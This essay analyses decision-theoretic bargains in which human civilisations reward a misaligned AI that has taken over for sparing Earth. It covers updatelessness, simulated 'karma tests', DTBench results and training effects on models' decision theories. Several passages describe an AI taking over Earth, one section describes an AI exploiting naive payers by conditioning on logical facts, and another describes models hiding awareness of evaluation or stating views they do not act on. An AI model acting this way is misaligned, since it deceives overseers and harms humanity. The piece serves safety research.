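Soares had said that safe civilizations would think a little longer and then stay out of a pool that insured against AI takeover. Greenblatt replied by asking him to imagine a mugging that depends on the 20th digit of pi, where Omega didn't know the digit when it made the deal but you could look it up. He thought this was exactly the kind of case UDT was meant to solve. On this analogy, the difficulty of alignment is like a digit that nobody has looked up yet, and everyone would want the deal before looking.

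Soares replied that nobody has a great account of how to be updateless about logical facts, but he sketched part of one. If the predictor is naive, you should calculate the digit and pay only if the result shows that you are in the world that isn't real. A predictor that wants you to pay in reality can let you know the digit, but it will reward you only if your decision doesn't depend on it. You then have to judge, also without relying on the digit, whether the reward is greater than the value of using the information. It may be for a late digit of pi, if you can tell that nobody picked the digit to cheat you. If the fact is closely tied to how you reason, you should refuse.

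An AI could use the naive trick to get rewarded by humans without ever sparing them. Suppose, at the usual odds, that the outcome depends on one logical fact, whether alignment is within humanity's reach. Humans win if it is, and the AI wins if it isn't. The AI's policy is to work out the answer after any victory and spare Earth only if alignment was within reach. Humans who win and model this AI will see the modeled AI conclude that alignment was within reach and spare Earth, so they will reward it. An AI that really wins will conclude that alignment was out of reach and take Earth.

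| What the AI would do after a victory | Within reach (20%): humans win | Out of reach (80%): the AI wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare Earth whatever it calculates | +10 planets | −1 planet | +1.2 |
| Spare Earth only if alignment was within reach, with naive payers | +10 planets | 0 | +2 |
| The same policy, with careful payers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Those offering the reward can therefore end up giving it to an AI that never spares anyone if they only run a model of the AI and watch it. They also have to check that its decision would be the same if the calculation came out differently, perhaps by altering the result as Nesov's Omega does. Soares left open how anyone could tell from an agent's reasoning which logical facts it was independent of.

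If the payers are careful, his test that the reward must be worth more than the information adds no new condition for the AI, as long as only its decision about Earth has to ignore the fact. The reward is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 planets on average. Using the information would save the AI one planet in the 80% case, so the information is worth 0.8 planets, and the AI should accept. In general, the reward exceeds the value of the information when p·b > (1 − p)·c, which is the original inequality for reliable payers.

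Soares also objected that the insurance deal resembled a contract that is void if you read the fine print. To qualify, a civilization would have to decide without taking its own competence into account, and without reasoning especially well. Competent civilizations would suspect the doomed ones of trying to cheat them, and he thought they would be more or less right.

Soares said that his argument wasn't decisive and accepted that a sensible agent might pay in a case that depends on a late digit of pi. Greenblatt agreed that asking what you would have committed to is only a simplified way of describing updateless choice, and that the plan could fail in many ways. But he pointed out that, as far as humanity now knows, it could be one of the civilizations that gives up resources under the bargain.

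Both sides of the bargain have a reason to calculate whether alignment was possible, because the answer could give the winner a reason to break it. If humans win, they may find that alignment was always within reach, so they never needed the AI's mercy. If the AI wins, it may find that alignment was never within reach, so humans could never have given it anything in return. When a logical fact alone decides who wins, one of the two outcomes is logically impossible, so either winner has to set that fact aside to keep the bargain.

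Soares's suspicion also applies here. Nobody hands the AI a contract, but if it ignores the fact that humans had no chance, the people who benefit are those who had none. To guard against this, the AI can estimate, before any calculation, how often humans who wrote about such bargains would have had a real chance. If it expected mostly hopeless civilizations to write about them, it should start from a figure well below one in five.

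### Remembering the history but not what it implied

Faville considered the worry that some facts are inseparable from how an agent reasons, and allowed that a civilization's competence may be one of them. But he expected an aligned AI to do the trading, and saw no reason why its makers' competence should be inseparable from how it thinks.

Faville split a civilization's competence into its physical history, down to the arrangement of its atoms, and the logical facts that determine what sort of AI a civilization with that history is likely to build. Together they nearly determine whether the civilization succeeds, but it is hard to predict much from either alone. He expected a trading agent to keep the history up to some cut-off, perhaps about the present day, and set aside some of the logical facts needed to interpret it. He thought this was much like setting aside a digit of pi.

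A victorious AI that followed this rule would take into account every test the humans skipped, but not whether skipping those tests was fatal. Suppose it once thought there was a 50% chance that skipping them was fatal. Humans who skipped these tests had a 40% chance of winning if doing so wasn't fatal, and a one-in-a-billion chance if it was. The AI has since worked out that it was fatal.

| What the AI sets aside | Chance of a human win | Reward needed if payers never fail |
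|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No reward is enough |
| How events after the cut-off turned out | 1 in a billion | About a billion planets |
| Those events, and whether skipping tests was fatal | 20% | 4 planets |

This distinction was missing when the AI had to choose between remembering the humans' mistakes and forgetting them. But it is hard to apply, because physical events can reveal logical facts, as a calculator does. Suppose that before the cut-off, humans trained many smaller systems and nearly all of them turned out misaligned, a result 99 times as likely if skipping tests was fatal as if it wasn't. Under Faville's rule, the AI keeps those results as part of the history. Its probability that skipping tests wasn't fatal then falls from 50% to 1%, the chance of a human win falls to 0.4%, and the required reward rises to 249 planets. If the AI also sets the results aside because of what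 they imply, it no longer keeps the whole history.

The rule also doesn't let an agent set aside facts that are determined by the core of its own thinking. Faville was defending this for an aligned AI, and the defense partly works for a misaligned AI that has won, since its makers' carelessness isn't part of how it reasons. But whether the makers' methods could have worked depends on how training shapes a mind's goals. The AI is a product of that process, and needs to understand it if it wants to build successors that share its goals.

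### What it costs to learn a fact

Martín Soto, who worked on this problem with Demski, wrote the forum post that Yudkowsky criticized for making updateless agents sound afraid of information. Soto argues in it that there is a fundamental trade-off. If you might one day face a mugging over the trillionth digit of pi, you have a reason not to let that digit affect what you do. Otherwise, the version of you that sees an even digit and the version that sees an odd one will each look after only its own world. But you also have a reason to learn and use the digit, because it might help you in situations you can't foresee. The same choice arises for every fact, and humans have already made it for many, including the first digits of pi.

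Soto argues that even if an agent learns everything and decides afterwards which facts to use, its two versions could still choose differently, because the rule for deciding would itself depend on everything learned. If the rule doesn't depend on those facts, the agent is being updateless about them. Yudkowsky would be content with that, because an agent can know a fact without letting it affect a particular decision. The agent still has to settle which facts may affect which decisions. Soto and Demski built a framework around an algorithm that gradually learns logical facts, partly in the hope of combining the benefits of learning and updatelessness, but became more convinced that the trade-off between them was real.

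Demski roughly wants agents to be updateless in all-upside cases, where whoever makes the sacrifice also gains, but he thinks updatelessness in mixed-upside cases fails once logical uncertainty is involved. An AI that spares Earth for the sake of worlds it has calculated to be impossible is a mixed-upside case, so his conclusion is awkward for the bargain.

Soto's trade-off goes away if you know exactly where a fact will be useful, since you can plan to calculate it there, use it, and forget it. The victorious AI may be close to this position, because it knows that it wants the facts about alignment when it builds successors and wants to ignore them when it decides about Earth. But it needs to be able to keep the two decisions apart. The bargain is worth only 1.2 planets to it on average at the usual odds. If the AI controls a billion planets, and real ignorance about alignment would raise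 its chance of losing them all to a bad successor by one in a million, that ignorance would lose it 1,000 planets on average. An AI that could keep the bargain only by not knowing these facts would therefore drop the bargain.

Soto's worry about timing also applies. In a game of Chicken, thinking about what the other driver will do may give you a reason to swerve, so you may be tempted to commit to driving straight before you think further. If both drivers do this, they crash. An AI that wants the payers' reward has a similar motive to commit to sparing Earth before it calculates whether humans ever had a chance. But at that stage, it knows much less about what else the commitment might affect, including any rivals it still has.

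### Simulated worlds with altered logic

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a 2025 post, proposes a way to keep the AI from trusting its calculation at all. It notes that simulators can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but could edit the minds of simulated beings so that they never notice certain truths and seem to confirm certain falsehoods. The post calls the part of mathematics and logic that decides who ends up ruling the universe "Kingmaker Logic". In a universe where alignment is easy, people could simulate one where it appears provably hopeless, let an AI take over there, and watch how it treats weaker beings. They would give it resources in the real world if it is kind and fewer if it is harsh, but they wouldn't punish it severely, since someone may be testing them too.

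If such tests exist, the AI doesn't need to reason about a world that contradicts itself, because the simulators' world is consistent and the AI's arithmetic is wrong. A reader of Nesov's post had similarly suggested that an agent that calculates an even digit should act as if it didn't know the digit, because it might be the copy whose calculation Omega has overwritten.

The post suggests that most agents who believe they are about to decide the fate of a universe may actually be in such a test. In a reply to a critic, its author more modestly called a test a very remote possibility that the AI couldn't rule out, but thought even this would make it worthwhile for the AI to spend a billionth of the universe on humans. If the reward were as large as the AI's whole universe, the AI should spend that billionth whenever it thought the chance of a test was above about one in a billion.

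One commenter doubted that anyone could fool every part of a superintelligence's mind. The post's author answered that a friendly superintelligence could run the tests, and could rewind and edit the simulated AI whenever it noticed an inconsistency. Another reply was that if humans ran such tests to sway an AI, that would be little evidence that other civilizations run them.

Matolcsi, whose own offer includes tampering with a simulated AI's estimate of humanity's chances, raised a more basic difficulty. An AI that doubts logic itself has endless hypotheses about who is testing it and what they want. The testers might be crystal people who care about unbroken rocks, or might want it to create new beings instead of sparing existing ones. The post's author thought the AI could be kind to every weaker agent, since there are around 10²² stars to share. Matolcsi agreed that there is room for humans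 and mosquitoes, but not for everything that might count as an agent or as existing. An AI might ordinarily guess that testers are more likely to want something simple, such as "be kind to existing agents", but it can't rely on that guess if it doubts logic. The post's author expected beings that love torture to be rare because evolution seldom produces them, but Matolcsi replied that beings in a world with different logic needn't have evolved.

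Matolcsi would start with trades between the winners in branches that have split since ChatGPT came out, and expand from there. He also had in mind a narrower version, which changes only how likely the AI's takeover appears to be and rewards the AI specifically for sharing with humans. He thought this might work, though he wasn't sure that one can speak of humans at all in a world with different logic. He still considered trade across different logics worth trying eventually, but saw a decent chance that it wouldn't work at all.

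## Whether a powerful AI would be updateless at all

An AI has to decide which state of knowledge to judge from, and which calculations to ignore, only if it is updateless. Companies can train an AI without choosing a decision theory for it. If the AI that takes over is updateless, it will be because its training happened to make it so, it rewrote itself to be updateless, or updateless AIs did better than their rivals.

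### Self-modification and competition

An agent that can rewrite itself would prefer a successor that sticks to the agent's plans even after learning more, so some movement toward updatelessness is likely. But a CDT agent would write a successor that ignores predictions made before the change. DiGiovanni argued about this with readers of a 2023 post on how AIs would bargain. One reader thought that if CDT agents often turned themselves into FDT agents, CDT would in effect have lost. DiGiovanni replied that they would change only how they act toward people whose behavior the change can influence. Another reader doubted that an AI would start with CDT. It probably wouldn't have a settled theory before it thought about the subject, and its first clear position could be something like FDT. Such an AI would have no date before which it ignored predictions, and payers who modeled it well could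 count on it to keep the bargain.

Updateless agents are also harder to exploit. In the game of Chicken described earlier, if everyone knows that Alice will look at what the other driver does and then respond, they can all drive straight at her, and she gets −1 every time. A driver committed to going straight gets 0 from anyone who yields and −10 from anyone else who is committed. Committing therefore stops being an advantage once one opponent in ten has also committed.

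Soto compares the committed driver to a gambler who maximizes expected wealth. Suppose you can repeatedly make a bet that doubles your stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time. Staking everything each time gives the highest average wealth, but you have a 99.4% chance of being broke after ten rounds. The Kelly rule, which maximizes long-run growth, has you stake 20% of your money each time, and you typically have about 7.5 times your original money after 100 rounds. Soto suspects that agents who keep updating may outlast updateless ones in the same way, because they don't bet everything on their prior being right. But he also thinks agents who update might be exploited until they have lost most of their resources. He is unsure which effect would be stronger, whether in AI training, in conflicts on Earth or between galaxies.

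The comparison is relevant to which AIs get far enough to take over, but it has little relevance to the bargain itself, where the AI risks one planet out of perhaps billions.

DiGiovanni argues more directly that competition works against agents who would pay in a one-off counterfactual mugging with no chance to commit beforehand, because paying leaves them worse off. He thinks competition favors agents that others treat well after observing them, not agents that do whatever would have helped if others had been able to observe them.

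Whether payers lose out to competitors depends on how many coins Omega tosses. Suppose it plays with 1,000 people who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse, in the same world, and tosses a separate coin for each. About 500 of the payers get $10,000 and the rest lose $100, so the payers end up $4,950 richer on average and should spread. But if a single toss decides for everyone and lands tails, every payer is $100 poorer than every refuser. The bargain is like the single toss, because in a world where an AI has won, no AI has received a planet from a human civilization that won, so no AI there has prospered by being willing to spare Earth.

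The pressure against such an AI would still be slight, because it faces the choice only once, after it has beaten its rivals. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) argued that even a superintelligence could keep a disposition that leads to obviously bad choices in rare situations, as long as it does little harm in ordinary ones. He counted refusing to pay Omega as a weakness because he judged dispositions by what an agent would want to commit to, whereas DiGiovanni would count paying as the weakness. Success in ordinary situations won't remove either one.

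The remaining consideration is habit, which favors updating. DiGiovanni notes that deciding based on what you know now works in the vast majority of situations. To keep the bargain, an AI would have to override that habit, work out what it would have wanted earlier, and convince others that it decides this way. He acknowledges that this may be easier for AIs than for humans.

Competition may also make AIs harder to predict. A commenter under Soto's post suggested that a driver in Chicken could base her choice on obscure details of her own memories, which an opponent couldn't reconstruct in time. An AI that protected itself from rivals this way might be just as hard for its bargaining partners to predict, and they would then have no reason to give it anything.

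### What people have estimated

Soto thinks it unlikely (below 50%) that most superintelligences will converge on the same clearly specified degree of updatelessness, or that this degree will be high. He also thinks it unlikely (below 50%) that they will all be able to judge from roughly the same state of ignorance and so trade with every kind of intelligence, including humans. He thinks a superintelligence's decision theory may be "up for grabs", so that different training or a different history could change it.

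The bargain requires much less than this. Soto describes countless kinds of agents that update on some facts and not on others. An AI could update on nearly everything and still set aside the fact that it won, even if no other superintelligence did the same. So his estimate doesn't measure whether the AI that takes over Earth would spare it. But if AIs differ a great deal, payers will find it harder to predict any one of them.

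Faville gave a 30% chance that an insurance trade saves humanity if nothing requiring fewer resources does, counting trades with aliens as well as with the AI that took over Earth. He wasn't sure how strongly AIs from Earth would converge on UDT, and thought that even if all of them did, their trades with the human side might not guarantee survival. He gave another 15% to something like evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which distant agents help one another because each takes its own helpfulness as evidence that the others are helpful too, and 10% to schemes that look similar but differ in substance.

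He suggested that UDT might be more common among AIs with more resources as judged from the prior, which is close to true by definition. DiGiovanni objects on these grounds to a 2014 argument by Daniel Hintze. Hintze found that UDT succeeds more than its rivals, but he measured success by expected value before any information arrives, which is what UDT maximizes.

Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over may still follow CDT, which is one reason his offer relies on simulations. The first AI's decision theory matters more than that of any superintelligence it later becomes, because the first AI could kill everyone before thinking much about philosophy. His plan requires only that the AI suspect it is in a simulation.

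### Tests on language models

Language models are the closest thing to a takeover-capable AI that anyone can test. The best-known test questions are about the original Newcomb's problem, which is like the transparent-box version except that the box that may hold $1,000,000 is closed. EDT and FDT recommend taking only the closed box, which is called one-boxing, while CDT recommends taking both.

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions on problems of this kind, now called DTBench. They found that more capable models, and models that reasoned better about decision theory, were more likely to one-box. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the current version as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test whether a model can work out, for example, what EDT would recommend in a given case. Random guessing would get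 40% of them right. The other 130 ask what the model itself would do or which theory it agrees with, and have no correct answers.

Anthropic included the test in its report on Claude Opus 4.7, which the 2026 blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses in detail. Among Anthropic's models, those that scored better on the first kind of question also agreed more with EDT on the second. The DTBench team later reported a correlation between a model's score and its rejection of CDT of 0.97 for Anthropic's models, 0.55 for OpenAI's, and 0.8 for all the models they had tested. They don't know the cause. Readers suggested that the models had learned their views from LessWrong, or that other companies had trained their models on Claude's output.

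None of this measures updatelessness. In the comments on the blog post, members of the DTBench team said that EDT and FDT agree on almost all their questions. Only a few, such as Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, separate agents that update from agents that don't. Leaving aside questions that mix decision theory with other issues, the team found 17 where Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, FDT and updateless EDT give the same answer as EDT, so disagreeing with EDT wasn't a sign of updatelessness. On two, updateless theories differ from ordinary EDT, so Opus 4.7 may have favored the updateless answer. The team was tentatively planning to measure updatelessness separately.

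No published result appears to score counterfactual mugging separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, has a section on decision theory, and the DTBench team says it found the same trend toward EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists no such section.

When someone directly asks which decision theory is correct, the strongest models tend to name an updateless one. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, from August 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. These answers are weak evidence against Matolcsi's worry that the first AI to take over will follow CDT.

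Current models' answers to decision problems are weak evidence of whether a powerful AI would be updateless, because small changes in wording can change what a model recommends. One researcher reported that a Claude Fable model took both boxes in Newcomb's problem when asked in the ordinary way, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think. Taking both boxes goes against functional decision theory (FDT).

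An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, shows a different weakness. All seven models tested chose one box in the standard Newcomb problem. When the questioner cut the $1,000,000 to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes and Gemini became much less confident. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, two boxes are now worth about $1,010 on average and one box about $991, so EDT and FDT also recommend taking both. One box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok calculated the same figures and still chose one box, so it may have been repeating a familiar answer instead of following any decision theory.

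A misaligned model would also have a reason to give the answer people want. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post, argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem is unreliable, you gain by praising one-boxing and then taking both boxes. Likewise, an AI that wants payers to reward it gains by promising to spare Earth, whether or not it intends to. Models may also notice that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being evaluated and doesn't always mention it.

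### How training can change the answers

The Kimi experiment tested whether ordinary training could change a model's views on decision theory. The researchers had Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The model tried each problem 16 times, and training reinforced the attempts that did better than average against the rest of the group.

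This training favors defection, even though every attempt scores lower as defection spreads. If nine attempts in ten cooperate, a cooperator gets 0.8 points on average and a defector gets 1.8, so training reinforces the defectors' reasoning. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory (CDT) as the correct theory, although none of the training problems mentioned decision theory. On DTBench, 24 of its answers moved from evidential decision theory (EDT) to CDT, and two moved the other way.

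The researchers say they chose this setup to make the effect easy to see. They think real training is very unlikely to include such problems in this form and that developers might easily reverse the effect.

The same kind of training would probably also teach a model to refuse Omega, though this is an inference because the experiment didn't include counterfactual mugging. When the coin lands tails, attempts that pay lose $100 and attempts that refuse lose nothing, so training reinforces refusing. When the coin lands heads, the model has no choice to make. Omega bases the reward on its prediction of the model, so every attempt gets the same amount and training reinforces nothing. Training would continue until the model always refused and Omega never gave it anything, although a model that always paid would average $4,950. If a company instead trained several models and kept the one with the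 highest total, it would keep the one that pays.

How a company trains its models matters, and a later system may go through a great deal of training that today's models haven't had. It could also rewrite itself after reading and thinking far more about decision theory than any current model has. A current model's answers about functional decision theory are evidence about the text it learned from and how it responds to questions, but they are much weaker evidence of what a successor would do with a planet it could keep.

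### Paying as a hedge

An AI might be unsure whether to be updateless. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, considers the same kind of doubt about CDT and EDT. It describes a version of Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure instead of money. One box holds one dose, and the other holds ten if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and none otherwise. Under CDT, you should take both boxes, because that saves one more life whatever the second box holds. EDT recommends taking only the second box, since you would then expect to save about ten lives instead of about one.

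One proposal is to hedge between decision theories, giving each one weight according to both how likely you think it is and how much it says is at stake. In one example, the first box is empty and the second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that one. Taking the empty box as well makes no difference under causal decision theory (CDT), but it matters a great deal under evidential decision theory (EDT). Even someone who is 90% sure of CDT should therefore leave the empty box, since they lose nothing by doing so. Its proponents don't claim to have settled whether hedging is right. Another view is that you should do what the correct theory tells you, even if you don't know which theory that is.

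"The Evidentialist's Wager" mainly argues that the universe probably contains many people like you who face similar choices. An altruist who follows EDT treats her choice as evidence about all of theirs, so far more is at stake for her under EDT than under CDT. An AI that wants paperclips wherever they are is in the same position, as long as the worlds where humans won are real. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds where AIs like it have won and 250 where humans have won and will give up ten planets each in return for Earth being spared. Under CDT, sparing Earth loses one planet. Under EDT, it is evidence of 2,500 planets gained and 1,000 lost, a net gain of 1,500. If the AI hedges between the two theories, it should spare Earth even if it gives EDT only a 1 in 1,500 chance of being right.

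Extending the argument to updatelessness is an inference, because the original compares CDT with EDT. Suppose the AI believes that only its own world exists. If it should update, sparing Earth costs c planets and gains nothing. If it should be updateless, the ordinary condition for the bargain applies. Let u be the probability the AI gives to updatelessness, and suppose it values a planet in its own world equally under both views. It should then spare Earth if

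u·p·r·b > (1 − p)·c.

This is the original inequality with the reward multiplied by u, so doubt about decision theory has the same effect as doubt about whether the promised reward will be given. At the usual odds, an AI that gives up one planet needs a reward of more than 4/(u·r) planets.

| Probability the AI gives to updatelessness (u) | Reward needed if r = 1 | Reward needed if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
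| 100% | 4 planets | 40 planets |
| 50% | 8 planets | 80 planets |
| 10% | 40 planets | 400 planets |
| 1% | 400 planets | 4,000 planets |
| 0 | No reward is enough | No reward is enough |

An AI that is 99% sure it should update could still keep the bargain, because a civilization with galaxies would give up very little by sparing Earth. The AI would have to be almost completely convinced by DiGiovanni's argument for that argument to lead it to take Earth.

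The calculation depends on how the AI compares values across the two theories. With a reward of ten planets and perfect payers, the AI spares Earth if u is above 40%. If it instead compares the certain loss of one planet with the 1.2 planets that a policy of sparing was worth beforehand, u must be above about 45%. MacAskill and colleagues say any argument of this kind needs a common scale, and propose one for CDT and EDT. An AI might decide that no such scale exists for updating and updatelessness.

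Hedging would also make the AI responsive to anyone who promised enough. If someone in another possible world would give it 1,000 planets for *taking* Earth, the AI would have to count that offer too, so it would need to estimate how common each kind of offer was.

An AI that is unsure also has a reason to wait. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, a book from the year 10,000 gives the correct decision theory, and you can buy it for $5 before you choose between the boxes. They think it would be reckless not to. A victorious AI could try to answer the question before doing anything irreversible to Earth. If u is 40% and the reward is ten planets, sparing Earth is worth 1.5 planets if updatelessness is right, so a definite answer is worth 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 planets. The AI would wait if it lost less than that by keeping humans alive in the meantime. Matolcsi worries that keeping them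 alive could delay the AI by a year, which suggests that it might lose much more.

The payers can hedge too, which gives them some reason to pay even though they have already won. Suppose a human-win civilization believes that only its own world exists, is 1% confident that it should be updateless, and values a living Earth as much as V planets. At the usual odds, an AI win was four times as likely as a human win, so if updatelessness is right, the promise to pay was worth as much to the civilization as 4V planets in its own world. It should hand over ten planets if 0.01 × 4V is more than 10, which means V above 250. Many people would value a living Earth far more than that, but a total utilitarian who counts Earth as one planet among many would keep the ten planets.
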